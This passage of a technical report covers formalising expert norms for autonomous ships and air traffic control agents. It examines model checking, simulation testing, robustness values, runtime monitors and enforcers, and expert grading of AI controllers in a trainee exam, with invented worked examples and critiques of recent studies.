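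Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, search through up to 5.1 million formulas. In their example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up another. At one point, the software's candidate formula requires only that a delivery happen at some time after every pickup. The software therefore asks the user to judge a robot that picks up, picks up again and then delivers. The user rejects this behaviour, which rules out the weaker formula. The software reaches the right formula after 16 verdicts if the user first mentions that a delivery should follow a pickup, and after 20 otherwise.

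In tests on 36 formulas, the method found all of them when it compared every rival formula, and on average it needed fewer than seven verdicts beyond the first ten. But a program simulated the user and never made a mistake. The method discards every formula that conflicts with any verdict, so one mistaken verdict from a navigator would permanently eliminate the right formula. It also can't find a norm that depends on something outside its list of predicates.

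Mendoza et al. (2026) raise two practical objections to such methods. The behaviours often involve many variables, which makes them hard to judge, and the number of verdicts needed can grow in proportion to the number of candidates. Replaying a voyage on a chart should help with the first problem, since navigators already read charts.

A system can also pass its tests while its formula is slightly wrong. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), 27 people taught a robot to set a table, 15 of them in person and the rest remotely. The robot made no mistakes in any test after in-person teaching. Yet across all participants, the median similarity between what the robot learned and the true formula was only 0.83.

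### Comparing the expert's verdicts with the formula's

Once the analyst has settled on a formula, she can measure how well it matches the expert's judgement. Suppose a navigator judges 40 recorded or simulated passes without seeing the formula's verdicts. The numbers in this table are invented:

| | Formula accepts | Formula rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator accepts | 23 | 2 | 25 |
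| Navigator rejects | 9 − 3 = 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Total | 29 | 11 | 40 |

The subtraction in the second row corrects for a typing error. The formula first accepted nine passes that the navigator rejected, but it accepted three of those only because the analyst had typed a limit of 10 knots instead of 8. Fixing the limit left six.

These six are missed violations, 40% of the passes that the navigator rejected. The two passes that only the formula rejected are false alarms, 8% of those she accepted. The formula and the navigator agree on 32 of the 40 passes, or 80%, but a formula that accepted every pass would agree with her on 62.5%. Reporting the two kinds of error separately is better, because a missed violation could lead to an accident, while a false alarm mostly wastes time or makes the ship needlessly cautious.

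The analyst then goes through the eight disagreements with the navigator. Perhaps in four of the missed violations the ferry passed very close at 8 knots, so the requirement needs a minimum distance. In the other two, the ferry might have sped up just after passing half a mile, and its wash still reached the yacht. Both false alarms might be cases like the yacht coming out of a marina, where the ferry couldn't slow down in time. Sometimes the navigator will decide that she was wrong and the formula was right. The analyst should keep a record of her original verdict too, in case she changed it only out of politeness.

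The error rates don't carry over directly to ordinary voyages, because the analyst chose many of the 40 passes for being difficult. Even at the same rates, false alarms would make up a larger share of alarms on ordinary voyages, where most passes are fine. In 10,000 passes of which 100 were bad, the formula would catch 60 of the bad ones and raise 792 false alarms, so 93% of its alarms would be false.

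After revising the formula, the analyst needs new examples to test it, because she fitted it to the old ones. Even if the formula caught all 15 of a random sample of new violations, it could still be missing up to 18% of violations at the 95% confidence level. To lower that limit to 5%, the formula would have to catch 59 out of 59, and the navigator would have to judge every one.

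## Using elicited requirements in verification and testing

Once the experts trust a formal requirement, engineers can use a model checker to search a model of the system for violations. A program can evaluate the system's behavior against the requirement in simulated scenarios, or search for scenarios that make the system fail. A monitor can check the real system as it runs, and an enforcer can prevent violations. Each use supports a different conclusion, and all of them depend on the numbers the analyst wrote into the requirement.

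### Model checking and the Rules of the Air

A model checker starts from a system's possible initial states and works out every state that could follow, until it finds no new ones. If a path breaks the requirement, the tool returns that path as a counterexample. Otherwise, the requirement holds for everything the model can do, including combinations that no tester would think to try. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the method as automatic and fairly easy to use, but warns that the number of states can grow too large to search. For example, ten yachts, each in any of 100 squares on a chart, have 10²⁰ possible arrangements, so engineers have to simplify the model.

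Webster and co-workers, who checked an uncrewed aircraft against part of the British Rules of the Air, wrote its control program as a belief-desire-intention agent. Such a program keeps explicit records of what it takes to be true, what it wants to achieve and what it has decided to do. They used a model checker called AJPF, which works on agent programs of this kind. As Sogokon and colleagues recount, the team formalised three rules:

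- Two aircraft approaching head-on, with a danger of collision, each turn right.
- An aircraft in the vicinity of an aerodrome makes all turns to the left unless told otherwise.
- An aircraft doesn't taxi on the apron or manoeuvring area without permission.

The team showed that the program met these requirements. They aimed to establish, at least in part, that the aircraft was equivalent to a human pilot who obeys the same rules.

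Explicit beliefs are useful here because they let engineers check the reasons for an action as well as the action. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that breaks the speed limit. A regulator would want to know whether the car had the wrong limit in its records or had calculated that speeding was the only way to avoid a crash.

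But a requirement about beliefs has the same loophole as the dressing robot's broken microphone. If the sensors miss an approaching aircraft, the program never forms the belief that should make it turn, so engineers need separate evidence that the sensors work.

The wording of all three rules came from the regulations, but somebody still had to decide what counts as a "danger of collision" and how far the "vicinity" of an aerodrome extends. A pilot's judgement would be relevant to both decisions.

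The study left out almost everything else in the regulations, which Sogokon and colleagues consider impractical to formalise in full. None of the three rules covers what pilots call airmanship, the counterpart of good seamanship, such as turning early enough not to alarm the other pilot. The proof therefore supports the conclusion that the program obeys three written rules, but not that it flies as a good pilot would.

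### Formal collision rules for ships

Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, formalised the collision regulations for two motor vessels in open water. Their formulas cover crossing, meeting head-on, overtaking, keeping course when the other ship has to give way, and acting in an emergency. They then ranked these in a rulebook, with the emergency rule at the top and the duty to keep course at the bottom.

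With their numbers filled in, the crossing rule is roughly as follows. If a crossing encounter will last at least 60 seconds, the ship that must give way has to turn right within 130 seconds. The turn has to be at least 20 degrees so that the other ship notices it. At some moment between 60 and 200 seconds, the two ships must also no longer be on a collision course.

The regulations specify which ship gives way and that it turns right, but not the 20 degrees or any of the times. Krasowski and Althoff chose 60 seconds as the time an officer would need to decide whether the encounter will persist, and tuned the numbers by hand so that a ship could satisfy the rules.

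They also had to leave out some of the parts that depend most on seamanship:

- **Safe speed.** Their formula only requires the ship to stay below a maximum speed. The simulated ship can't exceed that maximum, 9.5 metres per second or about 18 knots, so they dropped the rule. A ship doing 18 knots in thick fog would comply.
- **Emergencies.** A ship must minimise the risk if the other one fails to give way. Krasowski and Althoff found the regulations too vague on this point to formalise. They designed three emergency manoeuvres themselves and acknowledge that they can't verify that these minimise risk.
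- **More than two ships.** Their rules cover only two, because the regulations don't rank the duties that can conflict when a third ship is involved.

### Simulation with the requirement as judge

In a simulation test, engineers run the system through a scenario and a program checks the recording against the requirement. Krasowski and Althoff used their rules in this way to compare three software agents that had learned to steer a container ship by trial and error. The first had no special training in the rules, the second earned rewards for following them, and the third could only choose actions that complied. On 600 invented encounters, the average results were as follows:

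| Agent | Reached its goal | Collided | Rule violations per voyage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 86.8% | 3.1% | 2.65 |
| Rewarded for following rules | 90.7% | 2.9% | 2.24 |
| Restricted to compliant actions | 86.3% | 0% | 0 |

The last column may overstate the first two agents' failures, because a ship that turns when it should hold its course is counted as committing a new violation at every ten-second step. The restricted agent's zero is also less informative than it seems, because the rules used to count violations also determined which actions it could take. If 20 degrees is too small a turn, the agent's restrictions and the test are both wrong, so the test will not detect the error.

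The absence of collisions is better evidence because the rules don't guarantee it. If the 600 encounters are a random sample of their kind, an agent with no collisions in them has a collision rate below 0.5%, with 95% confidence. The researchers also used 49 close encounters from a month of real traffic off the US coast, but with so few encounters, having no collisions shows only that the rate is below about 6%. In both sets, the other ship followed a fixed track and never reacted, whereas a real crew would react.

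Simulation can handle a detailed, realistic system that is too complex for a model checker, but it supports conclusions only about scenarios similar to those someone thought to run.

### The robustness value

A pass-or-fail verdict treats a ferry that passes a yacht at 7.9 knots the same as one that passes at 3. The robustness value adds the margin. For the predicate "speed ≤ 8", it is 8 minus the speed, so 7 knots gives 1 and 10 knots gives −2. A program combines these values as follows:

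- "p and q" takes the lower of the two values, and "p or q" takes the higher.
- "not p" reverses the sign.
- "always p" takes the lowest value over time, and "eventually p" takes the highest.

"If p then q" means the same as "not p, or q", so its value is the higher of q's value and the negative of p's value.

Take the requirement that a ferry does 8 knots or less whenever a yacht is within half a nautical mile, leaving out the exception for a ship close astern. Miles and knots need a common scale, so let 0.1 miles count the same as 1 knot. An invented trace then gives:

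| Minute | Distance (nautical miles) | Speed (knots) | Margin outside half a mile | Margin below 8 knots | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 11 | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 9 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 7 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 7.5 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 7 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The requirement begins with "always", so the robustness value is the lowest number in the last column, 0.5. The ferry complied, with half a knot to spare at minute 3. If it had travelled at 9 knots in that minute, the value would have been −1, a violation.

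The choice of scale can change which of two voyages looks safer. One solution is to convert everything to time by dividing distances by the ship's top speed and speeds by its greatest acceleration. If the ferry takes 30 seconds to slow by one knot, half a knot converts to 15 seconds.

The value also depends only on the worst moment. A ferry that exceeds the speed limit by 1 knot scores −1 whether it does so for a second or for ten minutes. If navigators care about the duration, the analyst needs another measure, such as the number of seconds above the limit.

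### Searching for failures

If a system fails in one scenario out of 1,000, random testing needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. The robustness value can shorten the search because it shows which scenarios came close to failing.

Suppose a yacht comes out of a marina 2, 1.5 and then 1 mile ahead of the ferry in three test runs, and the robustness values are 3, 2 and 1. All three runs pass, so pass-or-fail results alone give no hint about what to try next. A search program can use the falling values to choose half a mile next, where it finds a violation. Krasowski and Althoff mention that Torben and co-workers formalised the collision regulations for this kind of automatic ship testing. Torben's team used Gaussian processes, a statistical method that estimates the results of untried scenarios from those already run and gives the uncertainty of each estimate.

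A failed scenario is solid evidence of a problem, though the fault may lie in the requirement. A search that finds no failures is weaker evidence, because the program may have concentrated on one promising area and missed another, and some failures give no warning. If the ferry's software crashes whenever two yachts transmit the same identification number, the margin may stay large until it crashes. The share of failures in a search also can't be used to estimate how often the ferry will fail in service, because the program was searching for failures.

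### Monitoring ships under uncertainty

A monitor on a working ship has to evaluate encounters before they are over, without knowing exactly where the other ship will go. The monitor in *Staying on Spec* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates a range of robustness values. It uses simulations of the other ship's movement to estimate a set of positions and speeds that the ship will very probably stay within, then finds the lowest and highest robustness values over that set.

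The formula here describes a dangerous encounter, so a positive value indicates danger. The ship takes evasive action as soon as the top of the range rises above zero, because at least one likely movement of the other ship would then create a dangerous encounter.

The researchers tried this in a laboratory pool with a one-metre model tug and a 2.6-metre model drillship, in still water and in waves about 3 centimetres high. They ran 40 encounters with each of three monitors. According to their percentages, the new monitor detected all 40 encounters and had no collisions. A monitor that used a single predicted path missed five encounters and had five collisions. A simpler, common type of monitor, based on how soon the ships will be closest to each other, missed one encounter and had one collision.

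The new monitor was probably better than the single prediction, but 40 runs are too few to distinguish it from the simpler method. A system that collides in 7% of encounters would still have about a 5% chance of completing 40 without a collision. The results also depend on the pool's waves resembling those used to make the predictions. Dietrich and colleagues checked this and found that the disturbance fell outside their assumed range in two of the 60 runs with waves.

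The types of encounter and the duty to give way came from the regulations, but the team chose the times to suit a small pool. An encounter had to persist from 1 second to 2.5 seconds ahead. To use the monitor on a full-sized ship, somebody would have to decide how far ahead a navigator should look.

### A monitor for spoken air traffic control

Pilots and controllers work largely by voice, so a monitor for their procedures must first turn speech into predicates. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (Luvini, Longo and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that transcribes radio speech, uses a language model to pick out instructions and replies, and combines these with data on aircraft positions. It then checks formulas such as "when a controller tells an aircraft to descend to a certain level, the pilot reads the instruction back within 30 seconds".

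If ten of the 30 seconds allowed have passed without a reply, this requirement is neither met nor broken. The monitor therefore has a third verdict, "inconclusive", and reports a violation only once the 30 seconds are up. Its verdicts also depend on what the recording includes. A landing that appears to lack clearance may have been cleared before the recording began.

The obligations came from documents of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards. Those documents included only one of the deadlines, the five seconds a pilot has to respond to an order from the aircraft's collision-avoidance system. The researchers chose the others, using published statistics on pilots' response times as a guide. These statistics show how quickly pilots usually answer, but a controller in crowded airspace might reasonably expect an answer sooner.

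To test the monitor on real traffic, the team annotated three busy hours at Allegheny County Airport in Pennsylvania without seeing the monitor's output. They found 12 violations, mainly involving readbacks. Their percentages imply these results for two of the language models they tried:

| Language model | Violations found | False alarms | Typical time per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, for checking recordings | 11 of 12 | 3 | 1.6 seconds |
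| Smaller, for live use | 8 of 12 | 6 | 0.3 seconds |

The formulas were the same in both cases, so the whole difference came from how accurately the models interpreted the messages. An apparent violation may just be a misheard call sign. Twelve violations are also too few to measure accuracy well.

The team also created 1,495 artificial situations by altering real ones, for instance by moving a reply to half a second after the deadline. The monitor gave the expected verdict every time, which shows that it applies the formulas correctly. The expected verdicts came from the formulas, so the test doesn't show whether controllers would agree with the formulas.

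Finally, the researchers replayed two accidents. In 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen, Germany, and 71 people died. One aircraft's collision-avoidance system had ordered the crew to climb while the controller was telling them to descend, and under ICAO procedures the system's order takes priority. The monitor reported the conflict 31 seconds before the collision. In 2006, a crew in Lexington, Kentucky, took off from the wrong runway, which was too short, and 49 people died. The monitor reported the wrong-runway takeoff 19 seconds before the crash.

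These results are encouraging, but both replays used data reconstructed from the investigators' reports, so they didn't test the speech recognition. The team had also used the same two accidents to work out what the monitor needed to do. The replays don't show whether a busy controller could have acted on the warnings in time, and Luvini and colleagues say that operational use would require trials with people. They plan to add local procedural conventions, which an analyst would probably have to elicit from the controllers who follow them.

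### Written rules and chosen numbers

Across these studies, the written rules supplied most of the structure and people's judgement supplied most of the numbers:

| Study | From written rules | From judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the Air | Which way to turn, and when to wait for permission | What counts as a "danger of collision" or "vicinity" |
| Krasowski and Althoff | Which ship gives way, and which way it turns | A 20-degree turn, 60 seconds to decide, the emergency manoeuvres |
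| Dietrich and colleagues | Types of encounter and the duty to give way | How long an encounter must persist |
| Luvini and colleagues | The obligations and one five-second deadline | All the other deadlines |

In the last three studies, this was mostly the researchers' own judgement. None of them describes interviewing navigators, pilots or controllers to obtain the numbers.

Such choices can differ even between projects that share a researcher. Krasowski and Althoff set their angle for head-on encounters at 5 degrees, whereas Dietrich and colleagues, who include Krasowski, count an approach within 10 degrees either side of the bow as head-on. A ship approaching from 7 degrees to the right could therefore be head-on for Dietrich and colleagues, which means both ships must turn, but crossing for Krasowski and Althoff, which means only one ship must turn.

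### How settings change what ships do

In *COLREG 2*, a report for the Swedish Transport Administration, Weber, Sanchez-Heres and Sjöblom (2023) examined how much such numbers matter. They mostly used collision-avoidance software that the company Wärtsilä was developing to aid navigators. In a ship simulator, they let the software carry out its own suggestions and varied two settings: how long before the ships' closest approach it acts, and the safety domain, an area around the ship that other vessels should stay out of.

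The software suggested different manoeuvres for the same encounter when the time was set to 18, 12, 6 and 3 minutes. A ship that acts later has to turn more sharply, but the type of manoeuvre also changed, so another ship's crew couldn't have predicted it without knowing the setting. A nearby buoy probably also affected the suggestions.

Changing the size of the safety domain had even stranger effects. In one crossing, a cargo ship doing 20 knots had to give way to a tanker doing 14.5. When both ships' domains extended 1 nautical mile ahead, the cargo ship turned and the tanker kept its course, as the regulations require. When the researchers doubled the size of the tanker's domain, the tanker turned as well. In another crossing, the cargo ship's domain extended only 0.37 miles ahead and the tanker's 1 mile. The cargo ship's software switched back and forth on whether the tanker was a danger,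 then turned the ship right. The tanker also turned right, to keep its larger domain clear, and the cargo ship then turned left and seemed to chase it.

The overtaking tests had a similar problem. The ship being overtaken is supposed to hold its course and speed, but in the simulations it never did. Each ship was protecting its own domain, and the setting did not account for which ship was required to keep out of the way.

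Weber and colleagues tested only in calm weather and good visibility, and Wärtsilä did not design the software to run without a navigator. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how often autonomous ships would get into trouble, but they show that two ships running the same program, with settings that each look reasonable, can still confuse one another.

The report also cites an analysis of 13 days of ship movements in Norwegian waters, in which ships acted on average 18 to 20 minutes before the closest approach. The safety-domain tests used 12 minutes. The Norwegian times varied widely, so there may be no single correct number, but an analyst who had asked navigators would have known that 12 minutes was rather late.

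### Sensitivity analysis

Experts rarely agree on one exact number, so the analyst should do a sensitivity analysis, in which she repeats the verification with values from across the range the experts gave and checks whether the verdict changes.

Suppose navigators name distances from 0.3 to 0.6 nautical miles within which a ferry should slow down for a yacht, and speeds from 6 to 10 knots. The analyst checks 200 simulated passes against each combination and counts the violations. With invented results:

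| Distance | 6 knots | 8 knots | 10 knots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 miles | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 miles | 31 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.6 miles | 58 | 21 | 1 |

With a speed limit of 8 knots, changing the distance from 0.3 to 0.5 miles hardly affects the number of violations, but changing it from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the number from 3 to 21. The analyst can now ask the navigators specifically about passes between 0.5 and 0.6 miles. She would have learned less by changing one number at a time, because the distance makes a great deal of difference when the limit is 6 knots and almost none when it is 10.

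This calculation takes little computing because the numbers are only in the judge. Changing them doesn't alter the ferry's voyages, so the program can reuse the recordings. The robustness value can make even rechecking the recordings unnecessary. In the earlier trace, the ferry's highest speed within half a mile was 7.5 knots, so it would pass with any speed limit down to 7.5.

Changing a number in the ship's own software changes the voyage, so the engineers have to run the simulations again. When Dietrich and colleagues doubled the period over which their monitor looks for a collision risk, from 10 to 20 seconds, the model ship started its evasive turn after an average of 4.0 seconds instead of 6.8.

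Some combinations may also be impossible to satisfy. Krasowski and Althoff point out that a ship must detect an encounter early enough to finish its turn before the emergency rule applies. If combining one navigator's reaction time with another's emergency distance leaves too little time for the turn, no ship could comply, so the analyst should repeat the realisability check for each combination.

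If the system passes only with the most lenient values, the verification report should state this. But the analysis covers only the range of values the experts gave, and the experts could all be wrong in the same direction.

### Enforcing norms while a system runs

A monitor reports a violation, while an enforcer changes the system's behaviour to prevent or correct it. The agent that could choose only compliant actions was under enforcement, because at each decision software removed the forbidden options from a list of 49.

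Krasowski and Althoff also added this restriction to the other two agents after training. Violations and collisions fell to zero, but on the invented encounters the share of voyages that reached their goal dropped from 86.8% to 44.0% for one agent and from 90.7% to 47.6% for the other. The researchers think the restriction led the ships into situations the agents had rarely practised. On encounters from real traffic, the drop was only a few percentage points. Enforcement can therefore make a system obey a norm but fail at its job, and it seems to work better if the system learns with the restriction in place.

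De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, enforced nine SLEEC rules on a robot that helps diabetes patients with diet and exercise. One rule covers a patient who isn't exercising during a training session:

- After a minute's rest, the robot shows the next exercise,
- unless the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case it encourages the patient,
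- unless it has already done so, in which case it asks what the patient wants to do,
- unless the exercises have caused a physical problem, in which case it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

The enforcer chose the expected action in all 750 randomly generated test cases, taking 76 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough for a conversation with a patient. Evaluation time grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses, so a much larger set of rules would slow it down. The team also ran the exercise rule on a humanoid robot, but without time limits such as the minute's rest.

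As with the air traffic monitor, the test cases show that the software follows the rules, but not that the rules are good. De Sanctis and colleagues asked four academics to review the rules. The four were chosen by convenience, and all had published research on SLEEC rules. They suggested improvements, such as a new rule for patients who complain during exercise, but the panel included no nurses, physiotherapists or patients.

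According to the researchers, the exercise rule has the robot consider physical problems only after it has encouraged the patient, so someone who stops because of a painful knee may first be cheerfully asked to carry on. They chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and they leave severe problems to another part of the robot's software. The order may be right, but it is a clinical judgement that a physiotherapist might well have questioned. The researchers also acknowledge that the rules may not cover every ethically important situation.

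Mistakes in a requirement matter more under enforcement than under monitoring. If the ferry requirement lacks the exception for a ship close astern, a monitor raises a false alarm, which somebody can ignore, but an enforcer slows the ferry in front of a tanker that can't stop in time.

### Tracing a failed test

When a test fails, the fault may be in the system, in the requirement or in the elicitation. Engineers should check the recording first, since a false radar echo or a misheard message can produce a violation that never happened. The analyst can then replay the event to an expert, without revealing the verdict, and compare her judgement with the notes from the original interviews:

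| Expert's view of the behaviour | Interview notes | Likely fault | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Agree with the requirement | System | Engineers change the system |
| Acceptable | Contain a detail that the formula leaves out or gets wrong | Requirement | Analyst corrects the formula |
| Acceptable | Don't mention this kind of case | Elicitation | Analyst interviews experts about it |

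Suppose a ferry fails a test because it passed 0.4 miles from a yacht at 12 knots. If the navigator objects to the pass, the ferry's software is probably at fault. If she approves because a tanker was close behind, and she mentioned tankers in her interview, the analyst left out an exception or set its distance too low. If she approves because the yacht was moored behind a breakwater, where no wash could reach it, and nobody had asked about moored yachts, the elicitation was incomplete, and other norms from the same interviews may have similar gaps.

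One expert's approval shouldn't be enough to excuse a failure, particularly if the expert knows that a delay would be expensive. The analyst can show the replay to several experts separately, mixed with replays of other passes. The analyst should also replay some tests that the system passed, because the system can't fail a test for violating a requirement that nobody has written down.

A requirement can also be correct today but not apply to the period under test. One warning in the Lexington replay was that the controller had cleared the aircraft for takeoff without naming a runway. Current procedures forbid this, but the rule wasn't in force in 2006. Each requirement therefore needs a date and version as well as a source.

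An assurance case keeps these connections in one place. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a particular use. For the ferry, the main claim might be that it passes yachts as competent local navigators would. Under it would come more specific claims, each with its evidence:

- The requirement expresses the navigators' norm. The evidence is the interviews, the navigators' verdicts on example passes, and a record of any disagreements.
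- The ferry meets the requirement. The evidence is the results of model checking, simulation and failure search, over the full range of numbers that the navigators gave.
- The assumptions hold in these waters, for example that yachts come into view early enough for the ferry to slow down. The evidence is traffic records and sensor tests.
- The operator will notice if any of this changes. The evidence is the monitor, and a procedure for reviewing its alarms.

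If a navigator later says that half a mile is too close in a strong wind, the analyst can follow the links from her interview to the requirement, and from there to every test that used it. Without the links, the analyst would have to repeat all the tests or guess which ones to repeat. Fisher and colleagues describe certification as a legal rather than a scientific assessment, usually with an external reviewer. The links also let that reviewer, who will not have been at the interview, trace the requirement back to the navigator's words, "half a mile, or a bit over".

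## Using experts as assessors where a norm resists formalisation

When a norm is hard to formalise, the analyst can leave part of it tacit and have experts act as assessors, grading the system much as examiners grade people. An assessor only has to recognise when the system falls short of the norm, without stating the norm in advance, and can explain each low grade in her own words.

### An exam for trainee controllers

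In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) gave two AI agents an exam meant for people. The researchers work on Project Bluebird, a partnership between two research institutions and NATS, the company that controls much of the UK's airspace. New NATS trainees take a five-month basic course that includes about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional airspace called Medway.

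The college tests 39 of the course's objectives in practical exercises. Typical objectives are "identify separation problems" and "appreciate relative velocity between aircraft". These name a skill without defining how to measure it, which is enough for an examiner who has the skill herself.

Over a year, the team held 15 workshops with working controllers and instructors to adapt the exam for machines. They kept four areas of competence: safety, planning, controlling (giving aircraft effective instructions) and coordination (handing aircraft to the next sector as agreed). They left out 22 detailed behaviours, including speaking clearly, checking that pilots read instructions back correctly and negotiating with neighbouring sectors. An agent could therefore pass without showing everything required of a trainee.

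The exam consists of three 30-minute exercises that candidates don't see beforehand. An instructor watches each exercise and writes a report, grading each competence as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. A separate certified assessor reads the reports and decides whether the candidate is satisfactory in each area. Candidates must be satisfactory in every area to pass.

There is no pass mark. A small, isolated error is unlikely to fail a candidate, but a pattern of errors may. The assessor therefore judges both what counts as an error and how much error is too much.

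### The interview-based agent and the optimiser

The researchers built the agent Hawk from interviews with experts, discussions with instructors and training materials. It follows a decision tree, with one set of rules for keeping aircraft apart and another for shortening their routes. The other agent, Falcon, searches for the most efficient set of flight paths that meets its safety and exit conditions. The assessor decided as follows on whether each agent was satisfactory:

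| Agent and date of exam | Coordination | Planning | Controlling | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | yes | no | no | no |
| Hawk, January 2025 | no | no | no | no |
| Hawk, August 2025 | yes | yes | yes | no |

In January, Hawk got better marks than Falcon for controlling in the individual exercises, though they were still below satisfactory. Carvell and colleagues attribute the higher marks to the interviews, which gave Hawk techniques that instructors recognised. Falcon did better at coordination because its designers had made the agreed exit level a condition that every plan must meet. The optimiser had no trouble with an exit level, which is easy to write as a formula, but it did worse where good work was harder to define.

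The developers used the written reports to improve Hawk. In January, three aircraft missed their exit levels, and the assessor commented that plans were short-term and "did not always feel fully developed". The developers changed Hawk to find conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position in advance. In August, every aircraft reached its exit level, and the assessor noted the early positioning with approval.

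This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one agent. Carvell and colleagues describe only three exam exercises, so the developers had probably read reports on the same exercises before the second attempt. Each time an assessor explains the results, developers learn more about the hidden test.

### Separated, but not safely enough

Controllers on the course must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The assessor's summary for Falcon records no loss of separation in any exercise, but "multiple scenarios where safety was not ensured". Hawk's summary also records no loss of separation, but lists one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation. A program that only counted losses of separation would have given both agents full marks.

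The instructors were applying a stricter norm from the course, which teaches that aircraft should stay separated even if the controller gives no further instructions. The radio might fail, or a pilot might be slow to respond.

Suppose one aircraft is flying level at 30,000 feet and another, at 26,000 feet, wants to climb to 34,000. If it climbs at 1,000 feet a minute, it will reach the first aircraft's level after four minutes, when the two will be 3 miles apart. One controller clears it to 34,000 feet, intending to turn it later. She turns it after two minutes, and the aircraft pass 8 miles apart. Another controller clears it only to 29,000 feet and lets it continue once the aircraft have passed. Both keep the aircraft legally separated, but for two minutes the first controller's plan depends on her being able to speak to the pilot again.

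### Writing the norm as a formula

A recording of the flight can't show whether separation was ensured, because it contains only what happened, not what would have happened without the turn. A program therefore has to simulate the alternative. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of another Bluebird agent, Mallard, that does this. Before giving an instruction, Mallard simulates the traffic under different winds and pilot delays. It also simulates 15 minutes in which communication fails and every aircraft continues on its last instruction. It rejects a plan if aircraft get too close in any of these simulations.

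The same idea can be turned into a requirement for judging any agent. With time in seconds, for each pair of aircraft:

- separated: horizontal distance ≥ 5 nautical miles ∨ vertical distance ≥ 1,000 feet
- ensured: in every simulated future without further instructions, □[0,900] separated
- requirement: □ ensured

The first controller in the example breaks this requirement as soon as she clears the climb to 34,000 feet, while the second meets it. Two aircraft may already be in conflict when they enter the sector, so the formula would also need a time limit for resolving such conflicts. The analyst would have to ask controllers what that limit should be.

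This formula would probably catch many of the failures that the instructors reported, but it would still miss some problems. The simulation covers only the uncertainties that somebody has listed, whereas the instructors' standard extends to "any other relevant source of uncertainty", which is as open-ended as the list in Rule 6. For example, Mallard's designers assume that aircraft follow their instructions and that there is no severe weather. The program could also run too few simulations. If a plan is dangerous in 1% of possible futures, a program that samples 100 of them has a 37% chance of missing the danger.

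An agent could also satisfy the formula by being far too cautious, keeping every aircraft low and far from the others. Controllers made similar complaints when they thought aloud while watching Hawk and Falcon in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026). Hawk treated one aircraft as a risk because another was catching up with it at 12 knots, which a controller called "basically nothing". At that speed, a gap of 10 miles would still be 7 miles after 15 minutes. The controllers also couldn't understand why Hawk was still steering an aircraft that could have returned to its own route, and they called this "over controlling".

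An analyst may be able to formalise a remark that a controller makes during an assessment. For instance, the resulting requirement could be that an agent must release an aircraft within two minutes if the aircraft's own route would still ensure separation. Assessment can therefore also elicit norms that nobody mentioned in the interviews.

### How well the instructors agreed

A grade is of little use if it depends on who gives it, so Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently grade each of 19 recorded runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. They measured the instructors' agreement using several statistics, including Spearman's rho and Kendall's W.

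Spearman's rho compares two people's rankings. It is 1 if they put the runs in the same order, about 0 if their orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. For n runs without ties, it is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose two instructors rank five runs the same way, except that each one's best run is the other's third best. The differences in rank are 2, 0, 2, 0 and 0, so the sum of their squares is 8 and rho is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. In the study, rho averaged 0.59 over all pairs of instructors, about the same level of agreement as in this example.

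Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group from 0 for none to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.64. It adds no evidence beyond the average rho, because each can be calculated from the other. A W of 0.64 among seven people corresponds to an average rho of (7 × 0.64 − 1)/6, or 0.58, by the formula in CBU statistics Wiki's *Two effect sizes*.

The instructors agreed more than chance would explain, since shuffling their scores at random gave much lower agreement. Their scores were about as consistent for agents as for people, which suggests that the agents' unfamiliar behaviour did not make them harder to grade.

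Rank correlation does not measure strictness. An instructor who graded every run one grade lower than a colleague did would have a rho of 1 with the colleague, but might fail candidates whom the colleague would pass. Carvell and colleagues also used a measure that accounts for strictness and got similar results.

### Whether this is good enough for certification

*Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students* cites advice that reliability should be at least 0.90 for certification exams, 0.80 to 0.89 for moderate-stakes exams and 0.70 to 0.79 for low-stakes exams. It also cites a review in which the reliability of practical medical school exams averaged only 0.66.

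The instructors' 0.59 is not directly comparable, because it describes agreement between two individuals, while the advice is about the score from a whole exam. Averaging several people's grades cancels out some of their differences. If one instructor's grade has reliability r, the average of k instructors' grades has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0.59, the reliability of the combined grades would be 0.81 with three instructors and 0.91 with seven. Seven instructors could therefore grade the same run reliably enough for certification, but in the agents' exam one instructor watched each run.

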